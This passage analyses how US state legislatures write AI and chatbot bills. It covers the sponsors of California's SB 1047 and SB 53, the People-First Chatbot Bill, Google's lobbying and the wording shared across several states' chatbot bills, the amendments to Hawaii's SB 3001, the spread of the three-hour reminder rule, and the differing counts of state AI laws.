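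Staff probably matter as well. In 1990 California's voters passed Proposition 140, which limited spending on each legislator's salary, staff and expenses to the lower of $950,000 or 80% of the previous year's level, according to Gerber, Lupia and McCubbins (2004). *Legislative capacity limits interest group influence* (2024), by Kroeger, Alex Garlick and Paige Pellaton, uses Proposition 140 to study lobbying and reaches the conclusion stated in its title.

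### The sponsors of California's AI bills

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice (now Encode) sponsored SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic AI risks that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Economic Security California Action and Encode also sponsored its successor, SB 53, with the Secure AI Project, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). The table tracks the text through five analyses by legislative staff, starting with the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024).

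| Version | Main contents | Opposition |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, March 2024 | Before training, developers certify under penalty of perjury that a model won't have hazardous capabilities, or adopt safeguards, including a way to shut it down | Chamber of Progress and a coalition of industry associations |
| SB 1047, June 2024 | Covers models that cost over $100 million to train; requires risk assessments, with outside audits from 2028 | California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, Chamber of Progress and others |
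| SB 53, spring 2025 | Protects whistleblowers and plans a public computing cluster | None registered in time for the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis |
| SB 53, July 2025 | Adds published safety protocols and incident reports | Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress; California Chamber of Commerce unless amended |
| SB 53, September 2025 | Narrows some reportable incidents to those that cause harm, cuts the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and drops contractors from the whistleblower protections | Silicon Valley Leadership Group and others |

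Sponsors supplied arguments as well as witnesses. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies for the Center for AI Safety, told KQED that people could support SB 1047 without believing in a "terminator" scenario, because AI could also help hackers take down critical infrastructure. This argument was useful to legislators, most of whom would find an attack on the power grid easier to picture than a machine that escapes human control.

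The legislature also added its own ideas to SB 1047. In June 2024 the Assembly's privacy committee proposed the outside audits, removed an exemption and allowed a new state body to start updating the definition of a covered model in 2027. These changes strengthened the bill, so a legislature with technical staff can do more than accept or weaken a sponsor's draft.

But that staff analysis was hardly neutral. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) opens with a long quotation from AI company employees about the technology's risks. It calls the bill's requirements "not onerous" and "the bare minimum that Californians should expect". It corrects some misconceptions, such as the idea that the bill would put a kill switch in models people had downloaded, but members would have needed another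 source for the best argument against SB 1047.

SB 53 shows how much a bill can change after one chamber has approved it. The Senate passed it 37–0 on May 28, 2025, before Wiener added the requirements for safety protocols and incident reports. Senators later had to accept or reject the Assembly's version, but the Senate's committees had examined a much less contentious bill.

By September the list of contributors had grown again. Anthropic supported the bill, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, and Encode said the governor's office had helped shape the final amendments (CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*). The final text should therefore not be credited to the sponsors alone, and nobody seems to have published an account of who wrote each clause. The most distinctive contribution of the sponsors, Encode and Economic Security California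 Action, may have been their experience with an earlier failed bill, because they knew which parts of it opponents had attacked.

Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, sponsored California's AB 1064, which would have restricted companion chatbots for minors. The bill passed both chambers, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, the same month he signed Senator Padilla's milder SB 243.

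### The People-First Chatbot Bill

A group can also publish a model bill for any state to use. In January 2026 the Consumer Federation of America, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and Fairplay, which campaigns on children and technology, released one for chatbots. Winters, Williams and Bouffard (2026) wrote *People-First Chatbot Bill* using language from existing laws and bills where they could. They left brackets for details such as the name of the enforcement agency, and they offer to help legislators adapt the text.

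The bill covers any automated system that generates information in a way that "simulates interpersonal interactions or conversation", with no exemption for small companies or particular uses. Roughly half of the chatbot bills introduced in 2026 focused on companion chatbots, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026), but this one also includes general-purpose products. It would probably also cover an airline's automated help desk and a talking character in a video game, which would then both have to announce every hour that they aren't human.

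Many of the duties concern data. Companies could not target advertising based on chats, sell chat logs or train models on what minors type. They would need adults' consent to train on their conversations, and adults could download their logs. Chatbots could not imply that their advice equals a licensed professional's. They would have to identify themselves as chatbots before the first reply, every hour after that and whenever a user asked.

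The bill by Winters and colleagues would make a chatbot company liable for any injury it caused a user through the chatbot, even if the company had taken all reasonable care. Families would no longer have to prove negligence, but they would still have to prove that the chatbot caused the injury, which is often the hardest part of a suicide case. Winters and colleagues compare a harmful chatbot to a charger that starts a fire. However, a charger's maker is normally liable only if the charger was defective, and their bill doesn't mention a defect.

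The attorney general, district attorneys and cities could sue to enforce the bill, and users could sue over violations of their privacy or their right to be notified. The minimum award would be $5,000 for each privacy violation and $5,000 in total for all notice violations. If a company sold the chat logs of 100,000 users and a court counted one violation per user, the company would owe at least $500 million. Awards that large would make companies careful, and they explain why trade groups fight so hard against a private right of action, which lets individuals sue.

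The January bill left most of the safety rules to the attorney general, who would define the risks and choose how to measure them. Winters and colleagues filled in some of this in a revision that June:

| | January 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks to assess | Whatever the attorney general's rules describe | Death, suicide attempts, psychiatric emergencies, emotional dependence and compulsive use |
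| Publication | Monthly | At least quarterly |
| Duty to reduce risk | For all users, as the rules require | For users under 18, disable design features that create an unreasonable risk |
| Limits on profiling | Personality and behavior | Emotional characteristics and vulnerabilities |
| Longest storage of chat logs | 10 years | 5 years |

The June version is more useful to a legislator because it describes what the state is worried about. For example, it treats a user's distress at the prospect of losing access as one sign of emotional dependence. But the explicit duty to change a dangerous design now applies only to minors, even though the groups present the bill as protection for users of all ages. Adults would have to rely on published risk assessments and the threat of lawsuits.

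California's SB 243 requires chatbots to refer suicidal users to a crisis line, but neither version of this bill does. The attorney general could perhaps have required these referrals under the January text, and strict liability would also push companies to make them. The omission is still surprising, because the bill's supporters include parents of children who died.

The bigger practical problem is that the attorney general would have to choose the metrics. Measuring emotional dependence is difficult even for researchers, and other states, like Virginia, may have no agency with the expertise to do it. If a legislature passed this bill without paying for that expertise, the attorney general's office would face the same lack of expertise as the legislature.

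The bill was first introduced in Vermont, where Representative Monique Priestley had filed it by the time the groups announced it. More than 70 organizations endorsed it, from National Nurses United to the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, according to EPIC's *Broad, Diverse Coalition Backs New People-First Model Chatbot Bill* (2026). By July, legislators had also introduced it in Arizona, Illinois, Kansas, Louisiana, Maryland and South Carolina, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Celebrates House Introduction of the People-First Chatbot Act* (2026). Two Democrats introduced a federal version, H.R. 9619, that month. The groups' announcements mention no state that had enacted the bill.

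EPIC also comments on chatbot bills that others wrote. In testimony on Maryland's HB 952, it called the bill unworkable and ineffective without amendments and warned of an expensive First Amendment lawsuit. Legislatures with few lawyers need this kind of legal advice, and Maryland got it for free. But EPIC also had a competing text to promote, so a Maryland legislator would have been wise to ask the attorney general's office whether the legal risk was that high.

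### Evidence, disclosure and money

The simplest complaint about sponsored bills is that the advocacy group chooses the evidence. A group that wants its bill to pass has little reason to mention doubts about it. The People-First bill, for instance, requires a reminder every hour, but neither version cites research showing that hourly reminders help or mentions doubts like those of JCOTS's analyst.

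The same groups also supply evidence through surveys and staff reports. Tulfo and Liu cite a Common Sense Media survey which found that 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion at least once, and JCOTS also cites the group's findings. Of the eight organizations JCOTS thanked for information, Encode sponsors AI bills in California, and Data & Society and the founder of Mothers Against Media Addiction endorsed the People-First bill. Their information may be accurate, but a legislator who gets the same information from a sponsor, a survey and a staff report could easily mistake them for three independent sources.

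Defenders of sponsorship reply that legislators can't know everything. Don Wagner, a Republican who carried 16 sponsored bills in 2013–2014, more than anyone else, told KQED, "I try not to come up here and pretend that I know everything." Wagner also wanted more disclosure. Combining sponsorship with more disclosure seems right, because when a bill analysis names the sponsor, members can ask what the group left out and opponents know whom to answer.

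Advocacy groups also counter the influence of companies, which know far more about their products and can afford more lobbyists. The groups are most effective on legal questions. EPIC, for example, can compare fifty states' definitions and predict a constitutional challenge about as well as a company's lawyers can. But it can't see a company's chat logs, so a sponsored bill does little to reduce companies' information advantage until a law forces them to publish data.

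Hall and Deardorff raise a more basic objection, that even honest subsidies favor whoever can pay for them. If lobbying works like a matching grant, legislators shift their effort toward well-funded causes without doing anything corrupt. The objection is usually made about business, but it also applies to philanthropy. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna that has long prioritized catastrophic risk from AI. It has given millions of dollars to the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm sponsored SB 1047.

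Funding affects which concerns advocates can bring to a legislature with a draft bill, a lawyer and witnesses. Lonely adults who like their chatbots have no organization comparable to the Center for AI Safety, though a rule against warm or romantic chatbots would affect them more than almost anyone. A donor's views don't make a bill wrong, however, and the center would presumably worry about catastrophes whoever funded it.

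Legislators often have difficulty finding out who funds an advocacy group. EPIC says that individual supporters fund its work, but that statement doesn't show how much comes from its largest donors. California could require legislators to disclose who drafted their bills, and could ask the groups sponsoring those bills to name their biggest funders in the committee's analysis. The rule would have to cover companies and trade associations too, or it would mostly burden the groups that already put their names on their bills.

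## How AI companies supply information and bill text

Companies know things about their chatbots that neither legislators nor advocacy groups can find out, so legislators have good reason to talk to them. But the companies choose what to share and usually want something from the bill.

### Briefings, testimony and edits

Private meetings are the hardest channel for outsiders to follow. Before the 2026 legislative sessions, Google paid state lawmakers more than $2,000 to cover their attendance at an all-inclusive summit that included talks on AI, according to Jacobin's *Google Paid to Fete Key Lawmakers at a Secret Summit* (2025). At such an event, company staff can explain a product in detail and legislators can ask basic questions without embarrassment. But a private meeting usually has no opposing witness and leaves no transcript, so outsiders cannot correct mistakes.

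Large companies also have the staff to follow up. The Ohio Joint Legislative Ethics Committee's *View Employer Legislative AER* (2026) lists 19 lobbying agents for Google in the last four months of 2025, about one for every seven legislators. Their work included bills on electricity and the state budget, and some of the agents probably had other clients. In California, Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to speak with Governor Newsom about SB 1119, a bill on children's use of chatbots.

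Trade associations testify in public and can describe problems that many companies share, including small companies without a lobbyist, but it is harder to tell which member has the problem. The Markup (2025) reported that Google organized opposition behind the scenes to California's AB 566 without officially opposing it. The bill, a privacy measure for web browsers, would make it easier for people to tell every website at once not to sell their data. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that this would be hard to implement, though DuckDuckGo, Brave and Firefox already offered the option. Legislators who are told that a requirement isn't feasible can at least check whether a competitor already meets it.

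Several associations can also make one position look like a consensus. Nebraska's banking committee heard LB 1185, a chatbot bill, in February 2026, and nobody spoke against it. The *Banking, Commerce and Insurance Committee* (2026) transcript records support from Google, the Omaha chamber of commerce, and Tech Nebraska, which is part of the state chamber. The Omaha chamber's lobbyist said her testimony would be "pretty similar" to Tech Nebraska's. Both business groups liked that the bill included no private right of action and protected companies that develop AI models. The senators asked the three supporters only one question, a joke about whether Google's conversations with the bill's author had been real or AI. Mary Pipher, a clinical psychologist who hadn't known the bill was on the agenda, told the committee that a chatbot can't be a therapist.

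Companies can use a redline, a marked-up copy of a bill, to show which words they want to delete or add. A redline can show a legislator exactly where a definition goes wrong, but it rarely explains what users would lose. A company's full draft bill gives a legislator definitions, duties and penalties that already fit together, but it doesn't show the options its writer rejected. A legislator who starts from that draft may never consider, for example, allowing private lawsuits, as the People-First Chatbot Bill does.

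Legislators learn nothing about chatbots from campaign money, only that a vote might hurt their chances of reelection. Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026) reports that AI super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, have spent record sums against state candidates who want tougher rules. The best-known, Leading the Future, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta set up its own group for state races. On the other side, the AI company Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. This spending can also influence legislators whom no group has targeted, because they can see what happened to a colleague. Democratic legislators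 in the chat group that Axios describes compare notes on industry lobbying, which may make the pressure a little easier to resist.

### Six bills that resemble an Oregon law

In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared chatbot bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska with Oregon's SB 1546, which had passed that month. The six bills were similar in structure to Oregon's but were more lenient toward companies in three ways. All but Georgia's exempted chatbots housed within another service. All six limited lawsuits and had careful wording about when a company must apply the rules for minors. Google had supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona. NPR investigated Google's part in the drafting that September, and legislative records from Hawaii and Nebraska document some of the company's work on the bills.

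Similar wording in four states' bills points to a common source. The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 1185* (2026) and Hawaii's SB 3001 list the same six exemptions in the same order and almost the same words. Legislators introduced the two bills two days apart in January, before Oregon passed its law. The Colorado General Assembly's *HB26-1263* (2026) uses most of the same wording to define the service, and the Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2311* (2026) defines an account holder in nearly the same words as Nebraska's bill. The shared wording doesn't show who wrote it or whether the legislators knew where it came from.

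Google also reused its testimony. It gave Hawaii and Nebraska the same four reasons for supporting their bills, in similar language. In Hawaii, it praised the bill for giving tools to parents of children under 13, but that was the age in Nebraska's bill, and Hawaii's used 16.

Google and the bills' authors didn't respond to Transformer's questions about the exemptions or Google's role. Some authors have discussed their bills elsewhere. At the Nebraska hearing, Senator Brad von Gillern asked Senator Eliot Bostar whether TechNet, an association of technology executives, had brought him his bill, LB 1185. Bostar replied that the bill began with his own interest in the subject and that he then worked with the industry on the right "statutory solutions". He didn't say who had written the text, and nobody asked again. In Colorado, Representative Sean Camacho told The Colorado Sun that HB 1263 incorporated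 parts of other states' measures. That bill also had support outside the industry, including from the advocacy group Healthier Colorado (*Colorado General Assembly Sends Conversational AI Safety Bill to Governor's Desk*, 2026).

Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project told Transformer that technology lobbyists supply full bill text and then use proxy groups to make the support look local. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, whose members include Google, said he hadn't seen a model bill, but described Google as "consistent on what they want to see" when it works with lawmakers on individual provisions. Both accounts could be partly right, because a company that asks every state for the same provisions will produce similar bills even without sending a complete draft.

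According to *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026), five of the six bills became law. Arizona's governor vetoed the sixth. Transformer had expected Nebraska's bill to die in committee, but legislators added it to a farm data privacy bill, which passed 49–0 (LegiScan, *NE LB525*, 2026). The laws differ from the bills in some important ways, but exemptions are still prominent in Colorado's law (Fox and Shah, *Colorado's New Chatbot Law May Be Defined By Its Carveouts*, 2026).

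### Which products each wording covers

The Nebraska bill as introduced and the first and last versions of Hawaii's bill show how much depends on a few phrases. Hawaii's first version comes from the Hawaii Legislature's *A Bill for an Act Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the last comes from the legislature's final text of July.

| | Nebraska LB 1185, as introduced | Hawaii SB 3001, as introduced | Hawaii SB 3001, as enacted |
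|---|---|---|---|
| Products covered | Services that primarily simulate human conversation | The same, including systems integrated into other platforms | Only "AI companions" that remember the user, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a personal dialogue |
| Chatbot housed within another service | Exempt, unless the other service is itself a chatbot | Exempt in the same words | No exemption |
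| When the rules for minors apply | The company knows or is reasonably certain that an account holder is under 18 | The same, but also for guests without an account | The same, for account holders only |
| Lawsuits | Attorney general only; civil penalties of up to $500,000 per company | Attorney general only; civil penalties of up to $1 million per company | No private suits; state consumer protection law applies |

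The first version of Hawaii's bill both covered and exempted chatbots integrated into other platforms, so a court would have had to decide which phrase applied.

Nebraska's original bill would require OpenAI to have a protocol for referring users of the ChatGPT app, whatever their age, to a crisis line if they say they want to die. But if a 15-year-old said this to My AI, the chatbot within Snapchat, the company would probably have no duties under the bill, because My AI is a feature of a messaging app.

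The additional rules for minors, such as the ban on romantic role-play, depend on what OpenAI knows about her age. If she gave her real birthdate when she opened the account, they apply. If she claimed to be 19 but often asks for help with ninth-grade homework, her family and the company could dispute whether it was reasonably certain of her age. If she has no account, the rules don't apply.

If OpenAI breaks these rules, her parents can't sue under the bill, but the attorney general can seek damages on their behalf and civil penalties of at least $1,000 per violation. At that minimum, the company would reach the $500,000 limit after 500 violations, so failing 50,000 teenagers would bring no higher penalties than failing 500. Her parents could presumably still bring an ordinary negligence case, but Hawaii's text bars using the law to "support a private right of action under any other law",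 apparently to stop families from citing a violation in a different kind of lawsuit.

Other products come out as follows:

| Product | Nebraska LB 1185, as introduced | Hawaii SB 3001, as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Replika, a companion app | Covered | Covered if it has all three features of a companion |
| ChatGPT or Gemini in its own app | Probably covered | Covered only if it has all three features |
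| My AI within Snapchat | Exempt | Covered only if it has all three features |
| Gemini summarizing a file in Google Docs | Exempt | Not covered |
| An airline's help desk | Exempt | Not covered |

Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition told a Hawaii House committee that the clause on built-in chatbots would exempt Google Gemini and Meta AI. That seems only partly right, since both chatbots also have their own apps. But whatever its purpose, the exemption favors large companies, because they can build chatbots into their popular websites, messaging services or search engines, which a start-up with a single chatbot app lacks.

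Hawaii's final law dropped the exemption based on where a chatbot is housed, but it doesn't cover a general-purpose chatbot that never asks an unprompted question about emotions. This limit may exclude more conversations than the exemption did, because many people use general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. The law also defines a user as someone with an account, so even the duty to refer suicidal users to a crisis line may not protect people who chat without one. Nebraska's bill didn't limit that duty to account holders.

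Critics raise two main objections to the knowledge standard. Jaisimha called it a "technical loophole" because a company could avoid the rules by not finding out who is a minor. Bagchi objected that it could push companies to verify ages or collect more data about behavior. Mick Tobin of the Young People's Alliance, a student advocacy group, proposed covering users whom a company "should reasonably know" are minors. Under his wording, companies would no longer benefit from not knowing users' ages, but they would have more reason to analyze private conversations for signs of age. Legislators have to choose between these risks, and companies could help by disclosing how accurately they can already estimate a user's age.

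### What Google asked Hawaii to change

Hawaii posts testimony on bills, so the effect of Google's requests on SB 3001 is unusually easy to follow. State agencies, Google and one small AI company submitted written testimony for the first Senate hearing, on February 10. Google supported the bill and asked for eight changes. Its requests are in the same file as Tolentino's (2026) *Testimony of the Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs*.

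The committees adopted most of them, according to the Hawaii Legislature's *Stand. Com. Rep. No. 2388* (2026). They changed the reminders for minors from every hour to every three hours, removed guests from the definition of a user, and delayed the law to July 2027. They also deleted the phrase about chatbots integrated into other platforms, which contradicted an exemption for built-in chatbots that had been in the bill from the start. In addition, they removed a duty to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and two notices to users that Google had called unclear.

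Google wanted to delete an enforcement clause that made violations an unfair or deceptive practice, because it said the clause amounted to a private right of action. Radji Tolentino, a lawyer in the state's consumer protection office, wanted the clause strengthened so that the office could enforce the law too. The committees sided with Tolentino.

The state attorney general's office recommended the most important cut. The original bill required companies to take reasonable measures against statements to minors that simulate emotional dependence or romance. The office considered this requirement vague and open to a First Amendment challenge, and the committees deleted it. Google had praised the bill's limits on romantic personas and continued to do so in March, after the committees had removed them. This suggests that companies were not behind every change that weakened the bill.

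Google's argument about suicide content was less convincing. It called the duty to prevent such content duplicative and "not technically feasible", because its products don't respond when they detect a prompt or output that breaks the rules. Yet in the same testimony it said it immediately refers people who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. California's SB 243 already requires protocols to prevent chatbots from producing such content, but Google, which cited that law as a reason for three-hour reminders, didn't mention it here. A committee with someone assigned to compare the two laws could have asked Google why it considered a duty already in California law infeasible in Hawaii.

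Critics had noticed the bill by the House hearing on March 24. Testimony collected by the Hawaii Legislature (2026) includes statements from Jaisimha, Tobin, and a 22-year-old who had grown up in Hawaii and wanted stronger protection against emotional manipulation. Tobin said similar gaps in six states' bills suggested coordination. He was relying on the Transformer article, which had quoted his organization's director, so a legislator who read both might have counted the same evidence twice.

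Trade associations objected instead to limits the Senate had added on using minors' data for advertising and on profiling minors to keep them engaged. TechNet and NetChoice (2026) both argued that these limits belonged in a general privacy law, and NetChoice noted that Hawaii has no such law. That makes their argument less persuasive, because Hawaii's children would have to wait for a law that might never pass.

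The final text was a compromise. It restored the hourly reminders and removed the exemption for built-in chatbots, but left out the limits on advertising and profiling. The law took effect when the governor signed it on July 14, without the delay that Google wanted. One clause, which closely follows wording that Google proposed in March, requires tools for managing a child's "screen time and account settings". Hawaii's law may well be better because the bill had several public hearings and critics had time to organize between February and March.

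### Who uses business's model bills

The best-known study of this kind of borrowing, *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (2014), predates chatbot laws. In it, the political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez searched state legislation for wording shared with model bills from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group in which companies and mostly conservative state legislators write such bills together.

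Legislators were more likely to use ALEC's text when they had less experience and when their legislature had less time, money and staff to develop its own policy. Conservatives and members close to business also used it more. Hertel-Fernandez argues that businesses are most influential where legislators share their aims and lack the capacity to write bills themselves. If this is right, a state that keeps its legislature small and part-time to limit government may give companies more power over policy.

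Text matching misses bills that have been reworded, and it can overcount when two bills copy the same older statute. It also can't show whether a legislator would have written something similar without the model bill. The link with resources is only a correlation. Conservative states tend to have less professional legislatures, so it is difficult to fully separate the effects of ideology and staffing, even with statistical controls.

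Later work suggests that copying isn't confined to ALEC. *Copy, Paste, Legislate* (2019), an investigation by USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity, used computers to compare model bills with nearly a million state bills. It found more than 10,000 bills over eight years that were largely copied from models, more than 2,100 of which became law. The models came from companies, industry groups and advocacy groups on both the left and the right. Kroeger's finding about experienced members in California fits Hertel-Fernandez's result.

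The six chatbot bills are too few to test the theory, but some Arizona legislators describe a similar problem. They told News From The States that a part-time legislature can't regulate fast enough to keep up with AI. A part-time legislator who wants to protect children from chatbots has an obvious reason to accept a finished bill from a company that also promises to support it.

### When industry input helps

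Companies can be right that a bill's definition is too broad, even when they benefit from narrowing it. Google told Hawaii legislators that their bill might apply to Google Maps, which has AI features for finding new places, and to document summaries in Google Docs. A student reading a document summary doesn't need an hourly reminder that it isn't a person. Tech Nebraska made a similar point about simple retail support chatbots. A legislator with no technical staff could easily overlook these products.

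But Google's solution went further than the problem required. A legislature could exempt only features that can't hold an open-ended conversation, which would exclude summaries in Google Docs but still cover My AI. Virginia's JCOTS proposed something similar, basing exemptions on a product's built-in limits. Google's example was useful evidence that the definition was too broad, but not that every chatbot inside another service should be exempt.

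Companies also disagree with one another, which can help a committee that hears from enough of them. Aidgentic, the small company at Hawaii's February hearing, builds tools on top of models from firms such as OpenAI and Google. It opposed the bill because businesses like it would be liable for dangerous replies from models they don't control. The bill protected the model developers from liability for other companies' products, a clause that the business groups in Nebraska had praised. Aidgentic overstated its case somewhat, since it could choose a safer model or filter the model's replies. But its testimony showed that protecting developers would leave the businesses that use their models liable, which a legislator who had talked only to Google might not have realized.

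The risk of dependence is greatest when a company is the only source for a claim. A committee can compare a definition with other states' laws and have its lawyers assess a constitutional objection, but it can't easily check how often a filter misses a suicidal message or how many teenagers a company could identify from their conversations. If the company says a safeguard won't work, members have to trust the company or risk requiring something impossible. Over time, they may stop proposing safeguards they expect the company to reject.

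Tolentino's office asked for $450,000 to hire a technologist, a lawyer and an investigator, who could have checked some of these claims during enforcement, but the final law included no money for them. At less cost, committees could require anyone who proposes an amendment to list which of their own products it would exempt. Google could have done that in an afternoon, and members would have known before they voted whether the change affected document summaries or chatbots that teenagers talk to.

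## How bill text spreads between states, and how large the patchwork is

Google's requests explain some of the shared wording in the 2026 chatbot laws, but legislators also borrow from other states without any company's help. Political scientists call the spread of laws between states policy diffusion. It can happen because legislators learn from another state's results, copy its text, or compete with it, for example by offering AI companies lighter rules. Learning and copying are easy to confuse because either can produce similar laws.

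Legislators writing chatbot bills mostly couldn't learn from the results of earlier laws. New York's companion chatbot law took effect in November 2025 and California's SB 243 in January 2026, when legislators elsewhere were already filing their own bills. Nobody knew yet whether either law had made chatbots safer. A legislator in Idaho could still know that SB 243 had passed both chambers, what its opponents had said, and that national companies would have to obey it in California anyway. Those are sensible reasons to borrow its text, especially in a legislature with few lawyers.

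Borrowed bill text can also go out of date. California enacted several more bills on chatbots and digital replicas in 2026, according to *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026), so states that borrowed from SB 243 that spring may already have an older version of California's rules.

### How much text legislators reuse

The best measurement so far suggests that state legislators borrow from other states' AI bills less than the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, implies. CCIA's *State Landscape Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says legislators "often borrow or mimic ideas and legislation from other states." Kim's 2025 dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, compared the full texts of more than 600 state AI bills from 2017 to 2025. Some of the similar pairs were one state's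 bill and its reintroduction in a later session, and others were duplicates within a single session. Bills in different states often used similar language, but Kim found only limited reuse of one state's text in another state's later session.

Kim's data end before the 2026 chatbot bills, which may well have more in common with one another. Similar text also doesn't show who copied whom. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) counts the exact five-, eight- and ten-word phrases that states' guidance documents for schools share. One of its examples of copying involves West Virginia, Utah and a template from TeachAI, an education initiative. Someone who compared only the two states' documents might conclude that one had copied the other, when both could have used the template. Several chatbot bills may similarly share a company's draft.

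### The networks between legislatures

NCSL reaches the most legislatures. Besides briefing committees and tracking bills, it runs a task force on AI, cybersecurity and privacy, where legislators and staff from different states can compare their work. This helps a member who is the only person in their chamber working on AI, though it is still easier to get a list of other states' laws from the task force than evidence about their effects.

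The Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group was closer to a drafting network. The Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that receives money from technology companies, convened the group, and Senator James Maroney of Connecticut led it. The forum counted more than 200 state policymakers from over 45 states as participants. Members discussed shared definitions and approaches, particularly for AI used in decisions about jobs, housing and other important matters. Free-market critics objected that this would spread European-style regulation before any state had tried it. The forum's corporate funding raises the opposite worry, that companies might favor a law they find acceptable.

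The broad laws that members discussed have since done badly. Colorado passed one in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect, with a narrower law based on notice and disclosure. Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill, Texas removed most of the duties on private companies from its version, and Connecticut passed a much narrower bill after two failures. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) describes a near-total collapse of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination. A network can help the same idea reach several legislatures, but its members still have to persuade their own colleagues and governor.

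### The three-hour reminder

One chatbot provision spread much more successfully. When a company knows a user is a minor, California's SB 243 requires it to remind them at least every three hours in a continuing conversation that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. California may not be the only source, since New York's governor signed a law in May 2025, five months before SB 243, that requires a notice every three hours for users of all ages.

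In March 2026, Gluck and Fryc's tracker listed ten pending chatbot bills that had passed at least one chamber. Nine required a reminder every three hours, and the tenth, from Maryland, required one every hour. The reminder's content and audience varied more than its interval. Oregon's bill required reminding minors to take a break, Idaho's required reminding minors that the chatbot wasn't human, and Iowa's required reminding all users that it wasn't human. Washington had just enacted a law with a three-hour interval for adults and an hourly one for minors. The three-hour interval looks borrowed from an existing text, because legislators who had each studied the question would probably have chosen a wider range of intervals. Companies can also spread the number, as Google did for a while in Hawaii by citing California's law.

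The rule may not reach many of the people it is meant for. A teenager who talks to a chatbot for 20 minutes nine times a day spends three hours with it but may never have a continuing conversation long enough to trigger the reminder. Someone who does get the reminder may already know that the chatbot isn't human and be attached to it anyway. The reminder could also cause the distress that JCOTS's analyst, Kira Allmann, warned about, for example if a user who has just confided something painful takes "I'm not human" as a rejection.

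Allmann's warning comes from expert judgment, not from a trial of three-hour reminders, and the notice may still help a young child or someone who has started to believe the chatbot is conscious. But legislators shouldn't assume the notice has no downsides just because it is easy to program. Future of Privacy Forum points out that recurring disclosures also raise First Amendment questions, because the state compels companies to make them.

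The states that chose an hourly interval could help settle the matter. If companies released the data, researchers could compare minors in Washington, one of those states, with minors in a state that requires a reminder every three hours. But the simplest way for companies to comply would be to give every minor in the country hourly reminders, which would make that comparison impossible.

### Counting the bills and laws

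Officials and trade groups often describe the patchwork by the number of bills introduced. In March 2026 the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, cited 1,200 AI bills introduced that year as evidence of states going in fifty directions. By early summer the figure was more than 1,500, in 45 states, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) by Engine, an advocacy group for start-ups. Most bills never become law, so these counts are a much better measure of legislators' interest than of companies' obligations.

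The longest series comes from MultiState, which counted fewer than 200 bills in 2023 and 635 in 2024. Its November 2025 analysis, *2025 Enacted AI Laws*, counted 1,136 bills and 136 laws for the year so far. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* later raised those totals to 1,208 and 144, and its tracking page now lists 145 laws.

Other counts differ from these, and some cover a narrower set of bills or laws. *Debunking The Deregulators* (Winters and Weiland, 2025) used a Vanderbilt University database and found 219 laws by August 2025, far more than MultiState had in November. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) gives NCSL's figures for bills focused on the private sector, and Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) counts only bills that could affect how private companies develop or use AI. Brennen, who directs New York University's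 Center on Technology Policy, counts laws and keeps those on data centers separate.

| Count | Scope | Bills | Laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState, 2024 | Anything related to AI | 635 | 99 |
| MultiState, 2025, to November 21 | The same | 1,136 | 136 |
| MultiState, all of 2025 | The same | 1,208 | 144 or 145 |
| Winters and Weiland, 2025, to August 11 | All AI bills in the Vanderbilt database | 1,065 | 219 |
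| NCSL, 2023 | Private sector | 86 | Not given |
| NCSL, 2025 | Private sector, including territories | 589 | Not given |
| Future of Privacy Forum, 2025, to October | Could affect private AI development or use | 210 | Not given |
| Brennen, all of 2025 | AI, without data center laws | Not given | 159 |
| Brennen, 2026, to July 1 | The same | Not given | 109 |

Much of the difference comes from how each group defines an AI bill. MultiState includes self-driving cars, facial recognition, study committees and budget items. A legal tracker published by LexBlog (2026) leaves out deepfakes, education, insurance, government use and several other subjects. MultiState would therefore count a deepfake law, a school policy and a task force as three AI laws, while the LexBlog tracker would include none of them.

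Trackers also count bills differently, so dividing Brennen's 109 laws by Engine's 1,500 bills would not give a reliable success rate. New York legislators often introduce the same bill in both chambers. MultiState lists both versions as introduced but combines them if they become law, so a bill that passes appears as two introductions and one law. The Vanderbilt database counts bills active in 2025, which can include bills carried over from an earlier year. MultiState's 2025 list also includes two Virginia bills signed in 2024, because that state's session spanned both years.

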